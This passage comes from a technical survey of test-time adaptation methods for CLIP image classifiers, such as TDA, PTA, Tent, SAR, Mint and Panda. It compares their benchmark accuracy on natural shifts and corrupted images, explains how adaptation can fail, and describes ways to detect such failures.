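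CLIP's prediction for this picture has an entropy of 0.66. If the places under "highway" are all filled by images with lower entropy, TDA doesn't store the picture. But if a place is free, TDA stores this river there, because it takes the pseudo-label from CLIP's own prediction rather than the corrected one.

### What the negative cache does

An uncertain prediction is a risky source of positive pseudo-labels. Karmanov and colleagues use such predictions to work out which classes an image does not belong to. For each image in the negative cache, TDA marks every class with a probability above 0.03, and later images lose some of their score for the marked classes. (In the paper's equations, the marks and the whole term both have a minus sign, which taken literally would raise these scores. But Huang and colleagues describe the negative cache as suppressing confusing classes, and *Training-Free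 Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also restates TDA with this term subtracted.)

For example, suppose an image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for three classes enters the negative cache. Its entropy is 0.38, and it counts against the first two classes. TTABC sets α′ to 0.117 and β′ to 1, so if a new image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the stored image, its score for each of those two classes falls by 0.106. With a similarity of 0.5, each score falls by 0.071.

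The deduction therefore depends only weakly on how similar the images are. Classes that often appear in uncertain predictions lose some score on almost every image, which would counteract any tendency CLIP has to predict them too often. The negative cache would have no effect in the river example. With only two classes, any prediction uncertain enough to enter the cache gives both classes more than 3%, so both lose the same amount.

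Karmanov and colleagues tested TDA with CLIP ResNet-50. On ImageNet, TDA raised accuracy from 59.81% to 60.82% with the positive cache alone, 60.83% with the negative cache alone and 61.35% with both. But they had chosen its settings on ImageNet's validation images, which favours TDA on that dataset. The ten fine-grained datasets are a better test because Karmanov and colleagues kept the same settings for them. Average accuracy on those datasets rose from 56.63% to 60.38% with the positive cache alone, 60.11% with the negative cache alone and 61.03% with both.

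Accuracy on ImageNet was highest with three positive and two negative images stored per class, and it was more sensitive to the size of the negative cache than the positive one. A larger cache has more varied examples, but it also includes images with less certain predictions.

### What other methods store

**Running class averages.** TDA discards most of the images it processes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, proposed PTA, which uses every image to update one running average per class, called a prototype. If *s_c* is CLIP's probability for class *c*, a new image with embedding **f** changes that class's prototype **p**_c as follows:

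$$\mathbf{p}_c \leftarrow e^{-s_c/h}\,\mathbf{p}_c + \left(1 - e^{-s_c/h}\right)\mathbf{f}$$

With the paper's setting of *h* = 20, an image that CLIP assigns to "river" with 90% probability gets a weight of 4.4% in the new river average. If CLIP assigns the other 10% to "highway", the image also gets a weight of 0.5% in the highway average. An uncertain image therefore contributes a little to several classes, whereas TDA's positive cache either stores it under one class or ignores it.

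PTA then mixes 99 parts of each prototype with one part of the class text embedding. It compares the new image with these mixtures, converts the similarities to probabilities and adds them to CLIP's own. The text matters most for classes with little evidence so far, because their prototypes started at zero and are still very short vectors.

Leaving the text out reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.10%, or chance level. Huang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that purely visual prototypes stop distinguishing the classes. But PTA's final prediction still includes CLIP's probabilities, so a drop to chance may also have a numerical cause.

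PTA is faster than TDA when there are many classes. On ImageNet, TDA may have to compare each image with 5,000 stored embeddings, and PTA with only 1,000 prototypes. On the same graphics card, plain CLIP processed 89 images a second, PTA 82, TDA 45 and TPT about one. *ETTA* (Dastmalchi, An and Cheraghian, 2025) also replaces the cache with embeddings that are updated with every test image, to imitate a cache of unlimited size.

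DoTA uses earlier test images to estimate a Gaussian distribution for each class. The mean starts from the class text embedding, and the covariance describes how much the images vary around the mean, which an average alone doesn't capture. If pictures of rivers vary a lot and pictures of highways very little, an image halfway between the two means is more likely to be a river. The drawback is that a covariance has many more numbers to estimate than a mean, from the same unlabelled images.

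TDA compares a new image only with stored images and class names. *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) proposes ECALP, which can also use chains of similar images. ECALP builds a graph with one node for each class text and one for each test image so far. In TTABC, each new image links to its three closest class texts and its eight closest earlier images.

Labels then spread along the links. If **Y** holds the class scores of all nodes and **W̃** the link strengths, scaled so that nodes with many links don't dominate, each round computes

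$$\mathbf{Y} \leftarrow \tilde{\mathbf{W}}\,\mathbf{Y}$$

After each round, ECALP resets the class texts to their known labels, so the text "river" always keeps the label river. Suppose image A is close to the text "river", image B resembles A, and image C resembles B but not A. The river label reaches A in the first round, B in the second and C in the third. TTABC uses three rounds.

When ECALP measures similarity between images, it also gives more weight to the embedding dimensions in which the class texts differ, because the others may describe the background or style. When a new image arrives, ECALP replaces the weakest links of earlier images with links to the new image where those are stronger, which avoids rebuilding the whole graph. It starts from the scores of previous images, but keeps only the top class for each and reduces its strength (to a fifth in TTABC).

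OnZeta estimates how often each class occurs from CLIP's predictions over the stream and gradually corrects a vector for each class. The frequencies can help with uncertain images. For example, if rivers are ten times as common as highways, an image that fits both equally well is probably a river. But the estimate starts from CLIP's predictions, so if CLIP labels many rivers as highways, highways will seem more common than they are.

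### Where earlier images help

The table gives TTABC's results for CLIP ViT-B/16, in percent.

| Method | Average of ten fine-grained sets | EuroSAT | Aircraft | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 63.76 | 42.02 | 23.76 | 46.08 | 47.87 |
| TPT | 64.99 | 42.04 | 23.73 | 47.94 | 52.12 |
| TDA | 66.49 | 54.14 | 23.64 | 48.57 | 48.83 |
| DoTA | 65.90 | 39.37 | 25.53 | 50.27 | 58.43 |
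| ECALP | 68.03 | 55.19 | 26.04 | 51.74 | 49.12 |
| OnZeta | 69.39 | 57.95 | 27.33 | 52.06 | 48.55 |

On the fine-grained sets, TDA, ECALP and OnZeta improve on plain CLIP's accuracy by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for TPT. Excluding EuroSAT, which consists of satellite images, lowers TDA's average gain from 2.7 to 1.7 points and OnZeta's from 5.6 to 4.5.

EuroSAT suits these methods well. Its class names describe satellite images poorly, but pictures of the same kind of land look alike, and there are about 800 per class. Once CLIP has recognised a few rivers, those images provide information about how a river looks from above that the word "river" lacks. TPT doesn't use earlier test images, and its accuracy on EuroSAT is almost the same as plain CLIP's.

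Earlier test images help little on ImageNet-A. Its classes have ordinary names that work well for most photographs, and its images are hard for many different reasons, such as an odd angle or a tiny object. Confidently recognising one dragonfly therefore does little to help a model recognise the next. TDA, ECALP and OnZeta all gain about one point or less, while TPT gains four by using crops and other views of the same image.

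Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation, though they didn't test it separately. The results on ImageNet-Sketch support it. Sketches share a style that methods can detect from a stream of test images, and ECALP and OnZeta gain about six points on this dataset.

On Aircraft, CLIP classifies only about a quarter of the images correctly, so many of the stored images probably have the wrong pseudo-label. TDA's accuracy stays about the same, and OnZeta gains 3.6 points. The earlier test that compares class averages with class names can show whether the images contain information that a store could use. Plain CLIP's accuracy on the same sample indicates how reliable the pseudo-labels would be.

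DoTA doesn't fit this pattern. It gains 10.6 points on ImageNet-A and loses 2.7 on EuroSAT. ZERO, which only votes over views of a single image, shows similar results. BCA, another method that accumulates class statistics, uses the most confident tenth of the views and also gains on ImageNet-A while losing on EuroSAT. DoTA's gain may therefore come from views rather than earlier images, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects.

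### How much of the gain comes from the prompts

Part of OnZeta's advantage over plain CLIP may come from its seven prompt templates, and ECALP also used several. Huang and colleagues also averaged OnZeta's predictions over five random orders of the test set. A live service can't do this, because it has to classify each image before later ones arrive.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared methods using the same set of templates. On the ten fine-grained datasets, plain CLIP averaged 65.64%, TDA 67.97% and PTA 69.38%. The templates can't explain the gains of 2.3 points for TDA and 3.7 for PTA. On EuroSAT, TDA still gained 14.8 points and PTA 13.9. CLIP's average is about 1.9 points higher than in TTABC, so using several templates may by itself account for roughly two points of OnZeta's 5.6-point gain.

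Published results for ImageNet-A conflict much more. Karmanov and colleagues report that TDA raised accuracy by ten points, from 49.89% to 60.11%, whereas TTABC found a gain of one point. Results also differ for BoostAdapter, which extends TDA's cache with views of the current image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues got 62.90% when they ran its official code, while TTABC reports 48.96%.

Using views differently could produce gaps of this size, since ZERO gains eight points on ImageNet-A from views alone. But TTABC's settings for TDA also include a filter for views, so the cause is unclear. Ten points is therefore an unreliable estimate of the gain from earlier images on hard, varied photographs, and it is worth running TDA with and without views on a labelled sample.

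### Slow starts and lasting mistakes

TDA's caches can't improve the prediction for the first image in a stream, because there are no earlier images to draw on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that cache-based methods overtook plain CLIP on Pets only after more than 1,000 of the 3,669 images. A deployment that clears its caches every few hundred images might never reach that point.

Wrong entries can also stay in a cache for a long time. A confidently mislabelled image has low entropy, so TDA replaces it only if another image with the same pseudo-label has lower entropy. Suppose stored image 6 in the earlier example is really a river and has a cosine of 0.90 with the new picture. The probability of "river" then falls from 79% to 60%. If image 5 is also a mislabelled river, with a cosine of 0.85, TDA predicts "highway".

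Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, found that the pseudo-labels in existing caches became less accurate as more test images arrived. They attribute this to CLIP's overconfidence under distribution shift, which makes low entropy an unreliable way to choose which images to store. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of cache-based predictions declined over time on Caltech101.

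Liang and colleagues' method, ReTA, makes several text embeddings for each class from different prompts and uses them to vote on the image's class. It gives priority in the cache to images for which the vote is stable and agrees with CLIP's original prediction. This can catch mistakes that depend on a prompt's wording, but it is less likely to catch those caused by the image embedding, because all the votes use the same one.

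Running averages may be less vulnerable. To test PTA, Huang, Zhang and colleagues reordered the stream to start with 1, 5, 10 or all of the images that CLIP had misclassified with more than 80% confidence. Average accuracy over ImageNet and the fine-grained sets stayed between 69.8% and 69.9%.

One reason is that an early image gradually loses its influence. Each later image that CLIP assigns to the class with certainty multiplies the earlier image's weight by e^(−1/20), or about 0.95, so after 60 such images about 5% of its original weight is left. The test didn't include TDA, so it doesn't show how much better PTA handles early mistakes than TDA does.

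### Why the order of the images matters

Huang and colleagues sorted test images by the entropy of CLIP's predictions and ran the same methods on them in both orders, easy to hard and hard to easy. On ImageNet-A, plain CLIP scored 47.87%, while TDA scored 49.51% with the easy images first and 48.11% with the hard images first. On Food101, TDA with the hard images first scored 85.22%, the same as plain CLIP.

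One would expect this from the replacement rule. If the hard images come first, they fill the cache with unreliable pseudo-labels just when accurate ones would help most. By the time better examples arrive, CLIP can classify most of the remaining images correctly without the cache.

The effect varies between methods. On Food101, ECALP fell from 87.34% with the easy images first to 85.65% with the hard ones first, but on ImageNet-A it did half a point better with the hard ones first. OnZeta changed by no more than 0.3 points in any order, although averaging over random orders may have hidden some of the effect. Nobody can choose the order of a live stream, but someone classifying an archive can sort the images by entropy and start with the most confident predictions. (Streams that deliver one class at a time are a separate problem.)

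A store can also become outdated. Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PTA's averages may adapt slowly when the images change abruptly, such as when a wildlife camera switches from day to night. TDA could have more trouble. If CLIP is less confident about night images, they can't displace the daytime images in a full positive cache, however many arrive. Emptying the store at such a change would solve this but would cause another slow start.

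## Restoring accuracy on corrupted images

Severe noise or blur makes CLIP's image embeddings crowd together, and changing only the prompt or the class text embeddings can't separate them. If noisy photographs of a deer and a heron have almost the same embedding, any set of class names will give them almost the same scores, so the model will usually put both in the same class. Adachi and colleagues consider this the main reason methods that help with natural shifts often fail on corrupted images.

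The table gives Huang and colleagues' results, in percent, for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. None of these methods changes the image encoder.

| Method | All 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 25.51 | 13.25 | 17.09 |
| TPT | 25.55 | 8.86 | 19.40 |
| ZERO | 22.95 | 3.78 | 23.46 |
| TPS | 27.43 | 11.04 | 29.84 |
| TDA | 27.86 | 15.73 | 19.29 |
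| OnZeta | 29.38 | 16.59 | 18.97 |
| ECALP | 29.76 | 17.45 | 21.20 |

TPT gains almost nothing on average, and ZERO does worse than plain CLIP. Both lose accuracy on Gaussian noise, probably because every crop of a noisy image is noisy too, so the model tends to make the same mistakes across views. Low contrast is an exception, possibly because AugMix's standard distortions include one that stretches contrast, which can make some views easier to recognise than the original.

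Methods that use earlier test images do somewhat better, since a stored foggy image can match a new foggy image more closely than a class name does. But even ECALP, which also uses several prompt templates, recovers only about a tenth of the 41.2 points that CLIP loses to corruption.

### Tent and the normalization layers

Recovering more accuracy requires changing the image encoder. Most methods adjust only the scales γ and shifts β in its normalization layers, which make up about 0.026% of CLIP's parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that adjusting these layers suits corrupted images because noise and blur change an image's low-level statistics, which changes the size of the features inside the network. For example, if noise makes one feature respond strongly in every image, lowering that feature's γ weakens it in all of them.

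CLIP's Vision Transformers compute the mean and standard deviation in these layers separately for each image. The older technique of re-estimating them from a batch of test images therefore doesn't apply, which leaves only γ and β to adjust.

Tent, which came out as a preprint in 2020 and at a conference in 2021, is the origin of this approach. It lowers the average entropy over a batch of *B* test images:

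$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

TPT also lowers entropy, but it first averages the predictions for many views of one image. Tent uses one prediction per image and many images. Deng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Panda*, write out the procedure, which comes to four steps for each batch:

1. Compute the class probabilities for every image.
2. Compute the gradient of the average entropy with respect to γ and β.
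3. Change γ and β by one step that lowers the entropy.
4. Answer with the probabilities from step 1, and keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

The first batch therefore gets the same answers as plain CLIP, and each update affects only later images.

Tent's average gain is small because it raises accuracy on some corruptions and lowers it on others. In Maharana and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy from 15.2% to 19.3% on glass blur and from 17.2% to 22.5% on low contrast, but lowered it from 11.2% to 5.1% on Gaussian noise. Tent makes the model's predictions more confident, which mostly reinforces mistakes when about nine predictions in ten are wrong. It also never resets during a stream, so these mistakes can build up until the model collapses.

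### Learning only from reliable images

SAR, from 2023, skips images whose predictions are too uncertain. Huang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.4 · log C in entropy, or 2.76 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This is strict for noisy images, whose entropy averaged 3.77 when Adachi and colleagues measured it on a similar model. SAR also steers the model toward parameter values where small changes don't raise the entropy much, and it restores the original model if the average entropy falls too low. On Gaussian noise, where Tent halved CLIP's accuracy, Maharana and colleagues found that SAR raised it from 11.2% to 18.0%.

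A model can make a confident prediction based on the corruption instead of the object. DeYO (2024) tests for this by cutting the image into patches, shuffling them, and comparing the probability of the originally predicted class before and after. Shuffling destroys the object's shape but leaves local texture, noise and haze in place.

Suppose the model gives a foggy image a 70% probability of "polar bear", and 65% after shuffling. The prediction evidently doesn't depend on the shape of a bear, so DeYO skips the image. If the probability of "deer" for another image falls from 70% to 20%, DeYO updates the model on it. Huang and colleagues required a drop of at least 30 percentage points and gave more weight to images with low entropy and a large drop. This check should work less well for classes that people also recognise by texture, such as "striped".

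### Pushing the classes apart

BATCLIP, from Maharana and colleagues, adjusts the normalization layers of both encoders, about 0.044% of all parameters. For each batch, it averages the image embeddings that share a pseudo-label *c* to get a class average **v̄**_c. It then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\bar{\mathbf{v}}_c\cdot\mathbf{t}_c \;-\; \sum_{c\neq l}\big(1-\cos(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_c,\bar{\mathbf{v}}_l)\big)$$

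The first term is Tent's entropy. The second draws each class average towards its text embedding **t**_c, and the third pushes the averages of different classes apart.

Most of BATCLIP's gain in its own experiments came from the separation term, although the researchers present the joint adjustment of images and text as the key to the method. On ImageNet-C, plain CLIP scored 24.51%. Used alone, the entropy term gave 24.03%, the text-matching term 22.83%, and the separation term 30.05%, compared with 30.72% for all three together. The separation term contains no text embeddings, so using it alone leaves the text encoder unchanged. Adjusting the text encoder therefore seems to add little.

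The relative sizes of the formula's terms may explain this. A batch of 64 images can have up to 64 predicted classes, which makes 4,032 ordered pairs. With that many pairs and a typical cosine similarity of 0.9 between class averages, the third term is about 400, while the entropy can't exceed 6.9 and the matching term can't exceed 1.

With 1,000 classes and only 64 images, most class averages consist of a single image, so BATCLIP mainly pushes apart images with different pseudo-labels. Adachi and colleagues' method, UnInfo, pushes every pair of images apart without using pseudo-labels. It minimizes entropy and the uniformity loss, their measure of how closely the embeddings crowd together. It trains small additional matrices in the attention layers instead of training the normalization layers.

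UnInfo changes the balance between the two losses as it goes. Its weight *w* depends on an estimate *I* of how much the predictions distinguish one image from another:

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} + \frac{1}{w}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}} \qquad w = e^{I-3}$$

If every image gets the same prediction, *I* is 0 and *w* is 0.05, so uniformity gets 400 times the weight of entropy. At *I* = 3, the weights are equal. UnInfo therefore spreads the embeddings out first and makes the predictions more confident later. A third loss keeps predictions close to those of a slowly changing average of the model. UnInfo improved on plain CLIP for every corruption in the researchers' tests.

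### How much accuracy comes back

The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent, for CLIP ViT-B/16 at the highest severity, according to three papers.

| Method | Huang and colleagues | Maharana and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 25.51 | 24.51 | 24.5 |
| Tent | 26.94 | 25.15 | 25.3 |
| BATCLIP | 30.91 | 30.72 | 25.6 |
| SAR | 31.62 | 29.73 | 31.8 |
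| DeYO | 34.98 | not tested | 29.0 |

All of these scores are far below the 66.72% that CLIP reaches on undamaged photographs. DeYO's best result recovers 9.5 of the 41.2 points lost, or less than a quarter. CLIP with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder scores about 39.6% on the same test without adaptation, so a user who can run it gains more from it than from any method in the table.

Across the papers, Tent gains at most one or two points and SAR gains five to seven. Results for BATCLIP and DeYO differ by five to six points between papers, enough to change which method ranks first. The papers use different batch sizes and learning rates, but none isolates the cause of the discrepancy. Of the methods in the table, SAR has the most consistent evidence, while DeYO has the highest single score.

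These methods help little with shifts other than corruption. In Huang and colleagues' tests, none of them gained more than 0.7 points on the natural-shift average or 0.6 on the fine-grained datasets. Maharana and colleagues found a larger gain on wildlife photographs, where BATCLIP raised accuracy at one camera location from 20.3% to 37.3%, but at three other locations it gained only one to three points. All of these results are for Vision Transformers, and BATCLIP lowers accuracy with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

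Computing gradients through the encoder also takes memory. Huang and colleagues measured a peak of 8.54 GiB for BATCLIP, compared with 0.75 GiB for plain CLIP. They also report 0.57 seconds per image for BATCLIP, but this figure would make more sense as the time for a batch. Maharana and colleagues report 0.2 seconds for a whole batch of 64, and Deng and colleagues processed 10,000 small images in 28 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for plain CLIP.

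### Mint

Embeddings crowd together when images are corrupted, an effect called variance collapse. Bao and colleagues designed Mint to reverse this by raising the between-class variance, which Mint has to estimate from pseudo-labels.

A small batch makes this difficult. In a batch of 20 images from 1,000 classes, nearly every predicted class has just one image, so its class average is that image. Raising the between-class variance then amounts to pushing all the images apart. Mint avoids this by keeping running averages over the whole stream: **z̄** for all images and **z̄**_c for the images with pseudo-label *c*. It also rewrites the between-class variance as the total variance minus the within-class variance, so that an image with embedding **z** and pseudo-label *c* contributes

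$$\lVert \mathbf{z}-\bar{\mathbf{z}}\rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{z}-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_c\rVert^2$$

If the averages are held fixed, the gradient of this expression with respect to **z** is 2(**z̄**_c − **z̄**). It therefore pushes every image pseudo-labelled "heron" in the same direction, from the average of all images towards the average heron. When all the images are foggy, both averages contain the fog, so the subtraction largely cancels it and leaves what distinguishes herons from the other images.

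For each batch, Mint goes through these steps:

1. Compute the embeddings and pseudo-labels with the original encoder, and update the running averages.
2. Compute the gradient of the between-class variance with respect to the normalization layers' parameters.
3. Average this gradient with those from all earlier batches.
4. Take one step in the direction of the averaged gradient.
5. Compute the embeddings again with the adapted encoder, and add them to a second set of class averages.
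6. Mix these class averages into the class text embeddings, and predict.
7. Reset the encoder and the optimizer, but keep the running averages and the averaged gradient.

Because of the reset in step 7, the encoder is never more than one step away from the original model. The optimizer, Adam, also restarts, and its first step moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, regardless of gradient size. The averaged gradient therefore mostly determines whether each scale or shift goes up or down. Mistakes can still carry over from batch to batch through the stored averages, but they can't push the encoder's parameters further and further from their original values, as they can with Tent.

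In step 6, the weight of the text embedding falls as more images arrive. After *K* images, it is 10,000/(10,000 + *K*), which is 91% after 1,000 images and 50% after 10,000.

The researchers also proved, for their simplified two-class encoder, that one such step always reduces the influence of a haze that all images share. The step also strengthens the class signal if the pseudo-labels follow the true class at least as closely as they follow a typical background or noise feature. That condition is plausible when most predictions are right but doubtful under the worst noise.

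The table compares Mint with other methods. It shows accuracy, in percent, for ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and running time for ViT-B/16 on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. WATT-S also adjusts the image encoder, using several prompt templates in turn and averaging the resulting parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 39.6 | 21 s |
| ZERO | 40.9 | 9 min 50 s |
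| TDA | 42.3 | 33 s |
| TPS | 43.1 | 9 min 58 s |
| WATT-S | 43.9 | 50 min 20 s |
| Mint | 47.0 | 1 min 7 s |

Mint gained about 12 to 14 points on glass blur, low contrast, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, but only 5.6 on Gaussian noise. On brightness changes it scored 67.7%, lower than TPS, which scored 69.2%.

The results in the table come from batches of 20 images. With batches of a single image, Mint still reached 45.8%, which makes it practical for a camera that sends one picture at a time. It does need a stream of pictures, because without the running averages a single image would provide no gradient.

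Bao and colleagues' main comparison of Mint leaves out Tent, SAR, DeYO and BATCLIP. Maharana and colleagues tested three of these on ImageNet-C with the same encoder and almost the same starting accuracy. Tent reached 40.6%, SAR 42.1% and BATCLIP 42.8%. Mint's lead of about four points over BATCLIP is therefore probably real, although the two papers used different batch sizes. It is unclear how Mint compares with DeYO. Bao and colleagues also adapted to each corruption separately. On an outdoor camera, Mint's stored averages would have to keep up with changes in the weather during the day.

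### Panda

Corruption can make a model predict the same few classes for many images. For example, it might label many different foggy animals as polar bears. Deng and colleagues call this prediction bias and measure it as the distance between the predicted and true class frequencies. They found that combining confident views of an image often leaves this bias unchanged or makes it worse, because altered views of a foggy image are still foggy.

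Their method, Panda, estimates the bias from deliberately damaged copies. It cuts all the images in a batch into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, mixes the patches and assembles new images from them, one for every ten originals. These scrambled images show no recognisable object but still contain the fog or noise. If **n̄** is their average embedding, Panda replaces each image embedding **v** with

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{v} - \beta\,\bar{\mathbf{n}}$$

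The similarity score for each class name falls by β times the average similarity between the scrambled images and that name, so scores fall most for the classes that the corruption most resembles.

Suppose a foggy photograph of a deer has a similarity of 0.255 to "polar bear" and 0.250 to "deer", while the scrambled images average 0.24 and 0.20 for the same two labels. With β = 0.2, the score for "polar bear" falls to 0.207 and the score for "deer" to 0.210, so the prediction becomes "deer".

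The value of β matters. In a one-dimensional model, let *s* be the strength of the corruption relative to the class signal, and *r* the correlation between the scrambled image's feature and the corruption in the original. Deng and colleagues show that accuracy with two classes is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1-r^2+(\beta-r)^2}}\right)$$

With *s* = 2 and *r* = 0.8, accuracy is 64.8% without the correction and 72.1% at the best setting, β = 0.8. The gain disappears at β = 1.6, and larger values push accuracy below the uncorrected level. In this model the corruption varies from image to image, but Panda subtracts the same vector from a whole batch, so it can remove only what the images have in common.

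Panda works alone or combined with another method. The table shows accuracy in percent at the highest corruption severity, with ViT-B/32 as the encoder for the CIFAR datasets and ViT-B/16 for ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 59.0 | 31.8 | 24.5 |
| CLIP with Panda | 61.6 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| TPS | 63.7 | 33.1 | 25.1 |
| Tent | 62.8 | 35.7 | 25.3 |
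| Tent with Panda | 71.1 | 38.4 | 28.2 |
| SAR | 63.3 | 39.1 | 31.8 |
| SAR with Panda | 70.7 | 41.7 | 32.4 |

Panda alone does worse than TPS, a method based on ordinary views, on CIFAR-10-C and only slightly better on the other two sets. The researchers report that Panda clearly outperforms such methods, but the figures they use for that comparison are for Tent with Panda, which also adjusts the encoder.

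Panda is most useful when added to another adaptation method. It improved all nine methods tested and added less than 10% to the running time. Tent benefits especially, perhaps because it no longer reinforces a bias towards a few classes. Huang and colleagues found an even larger gain on ImageNet-C, where accuracy rose from 26.94% for Tent alone to 31.78% with Panda.

Panda needs a batch with varied subjects. Using patches from a single image worked less well than mixing patches from the whole batch. If every image in a wildlife camera's batch shows herons, the scrambled images may still contain recognisable feathers and water, and subtracting them could lower the score for "heron".

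### Cleaning the image first

Another option is to repair the image and leave the classifier unchanged. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To clean a damaged photograph, one adds enough noise to hide the damage, then lets the model remove all the noise before CLIP classifies the result.

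Adding too little noise leaves the original damage in place, while adding too much also removes details of the object, which the diffusion model replaces with whatever was common in its training images. A blurred husky might come back as a sharp wolf. CLIP could then assign a wrong label with high confidence, even if its confidence on the uncleaned image would have been low, so its confidence after cleaning is a poor guide to whether the cleaning worked.

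Cleaning can help only if the damaged image still contains details that CLIP's encoder fails to use. How much it helps CLIP on ImageNet-C is an open question here, because none of the comparisons above includes a cleaning method. (DiffTPT, which scored 26.07%, adds generated views but doesn't repair the image.)

Huang and colleagues measured 21 seconds per test image for DiffTPT, which generated 32 views with ten diffusion steps each, or about 0.7 seconds per view. As a rough estimate, cleaning one image with 50 steps would take over three seconds on the same hardware if the time grows in proportion to the number of steps. That may be fast enough for an archive of a few thousand pictures but not for live video.

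Such a model is worth testing before use by adding the expected damage to some labelled reference images, cleaning them with the model, and comparing CLIP's accuracy before and after cleaning. The images whose predicted class changed will show whether the model restored the object or invented one. The same test can include ordinary image processing. If the only problem is low contrast, stretching the contrast takes almost no compute and is much less likely to make a husky look like a wolf.

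## How adaptation fails and how to notice

Adaptation can make a model much less accurate than plain CLIP, and in some cases little better than random guessing. The adapted model still returns a class and a confidence for every image, so without labels the failure is easy to miss.

One safeguard that takes little compute is to run plain CLIP alongside the adapted model and record how often their predictions differ. The models' accuracy can differ only through images on which they predict different classes, so if they disagree on 3% of images, adaptation can't have raised or lowered accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. A disagreement rate of 45% means that adaptation has changed many predictions, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

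Labeling only images on which the adapted and original models disagree is enough to estimate whether adaptation improved accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 images, and a random 100 of those 600 are labeled. The labels show that adaptation corrected 45 predictions, made 30 correct ones wrong and replaced one wrong class with another in 25. The estimated net gain is 15% of 6%, or 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.0 points. A random sample of the whole stream would need about 1,700 labels for the same precision.

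### Errors that build up

TPT tunes the prompt to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, and it normally resets the prompt after each image. Huang and colleagues removed the resets and measured accuracy on ImageNet-A in windows of 500 images, using CLIP ViT-B/16. Accuracy fell from 50.6% in the first window to 41.2% in the second, 17.4% in the third and 10.8% in the fourth, then stayed below 10% and ended at 3.3%. Without adaptation, CLIP scores 47.9% on the whole set.

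The collapse happens because all classes share the prompt vectors, and each image starts from the prompt as the previous image left it. A step towards a wrong class can therefore make that class more likely for the next image too. If it does, the next step raises the wrong class's probability further.

To test whether wrong predictions were the cause, the researchers used the true labels to pick only views that the model classified correctly, then replaced some of them with misclassified views of the same image. The table gives accuracy in percent, still without resets. HisTPT is a variant of TPT that also uses stored information from earlier images.

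| Views used for the update | Window 1 | Window 4 | Window 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT's own choice | 50.6 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Only correct views | 64.1 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Up to 20% replaced by wrong views | 64.2 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| Up to 50% replaced by wrong views | 29.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| HisTPT | 49.8 | 46.0 | 51.8 |

Updating the same prompt thousands of times is therefore not harmful in itself. The model withstood some wrong views but collapsed when about half of the views were wrong. The accuracies above 60% aren't a realistic target, though, because lowering entropy on correct views alone is almost the same as training on the true labels.

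Entropy is a poor warning sign here. For plain CLIP, low entropy usually goes with high accuracy, but a model can reach zero entropy by predicting the same class for every image with complete certainty. Better signs are that the adapted model increasingly disagrees with plain CLIP and that a few classes make up a growing share of its predictions. If plain CLIP did about as well in the last window of this experiment as on the whole set, the two models must have disagreed on roughly 45% of images or more in that window. A more direct check is to classify a few hundred labelled reference images with the current adapted model from time to time, without updating it on them.

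Periodic resets limit the damage, but Huang and colleagues found larger losses with longer intervals between resets. As a rough estimate from the window figures, TPT's accuracy would stay near 50% with a reset every 500 images and would be about 30% with a reset every 2,000. Both are below the 52.1% that TPT gets by resetting after every image, so there is no reason to carry its prompt forward.

The choice is harder for methods that adjust the normalization layers, because frequent resets also discard what they have learned about a corruption. HisTPT avoids the collapse without resets, but it only matches plain CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Huang and colleagues also suggest resetting the parameters while keeping useful information in a store outside the model.

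### Streams that arrive one class at a time

An online method can gain or lose accuracy when images arrive in long runs of one class, such as a week of herons at a wildlife camera. As Huang and colleagues sorted test streams more strongly by class, most online methods got slightly worse but stayed close to plain CLIP.

One likely reason is that these methods learn about the past stream as a whole. When the first deer arrives after a thousand herons, a cache contains no deer, and a running estimate of class frequencies favors heron. The methods did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to what CLIP had already learned about the class names.

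StatA and MOON did much better. In the extreme case, where all images of one class arrive before the next class begins, StatA reached 53.51% accuracy and MOON reached 71.02%. The text doesn't name the test set, so these figures can't be compared with the accuracies in other tables. Huang and Liu, two of the researchers behind the benchmark, also developed MOON, so an independent test of its lead would be useful.

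Both methods classify a whole batch jointly, which allows them to use the class frequencies within that batch. A much simpler calculation shows why this helps. Let *p_ic* be CLIP's probability that image *i* belongs to class *c*, *q_ic* the corrected probability, and π_c the estimated frequency of class *c* among the *B* images in the batch. Starting with equal frequencies, one repeats two steps:

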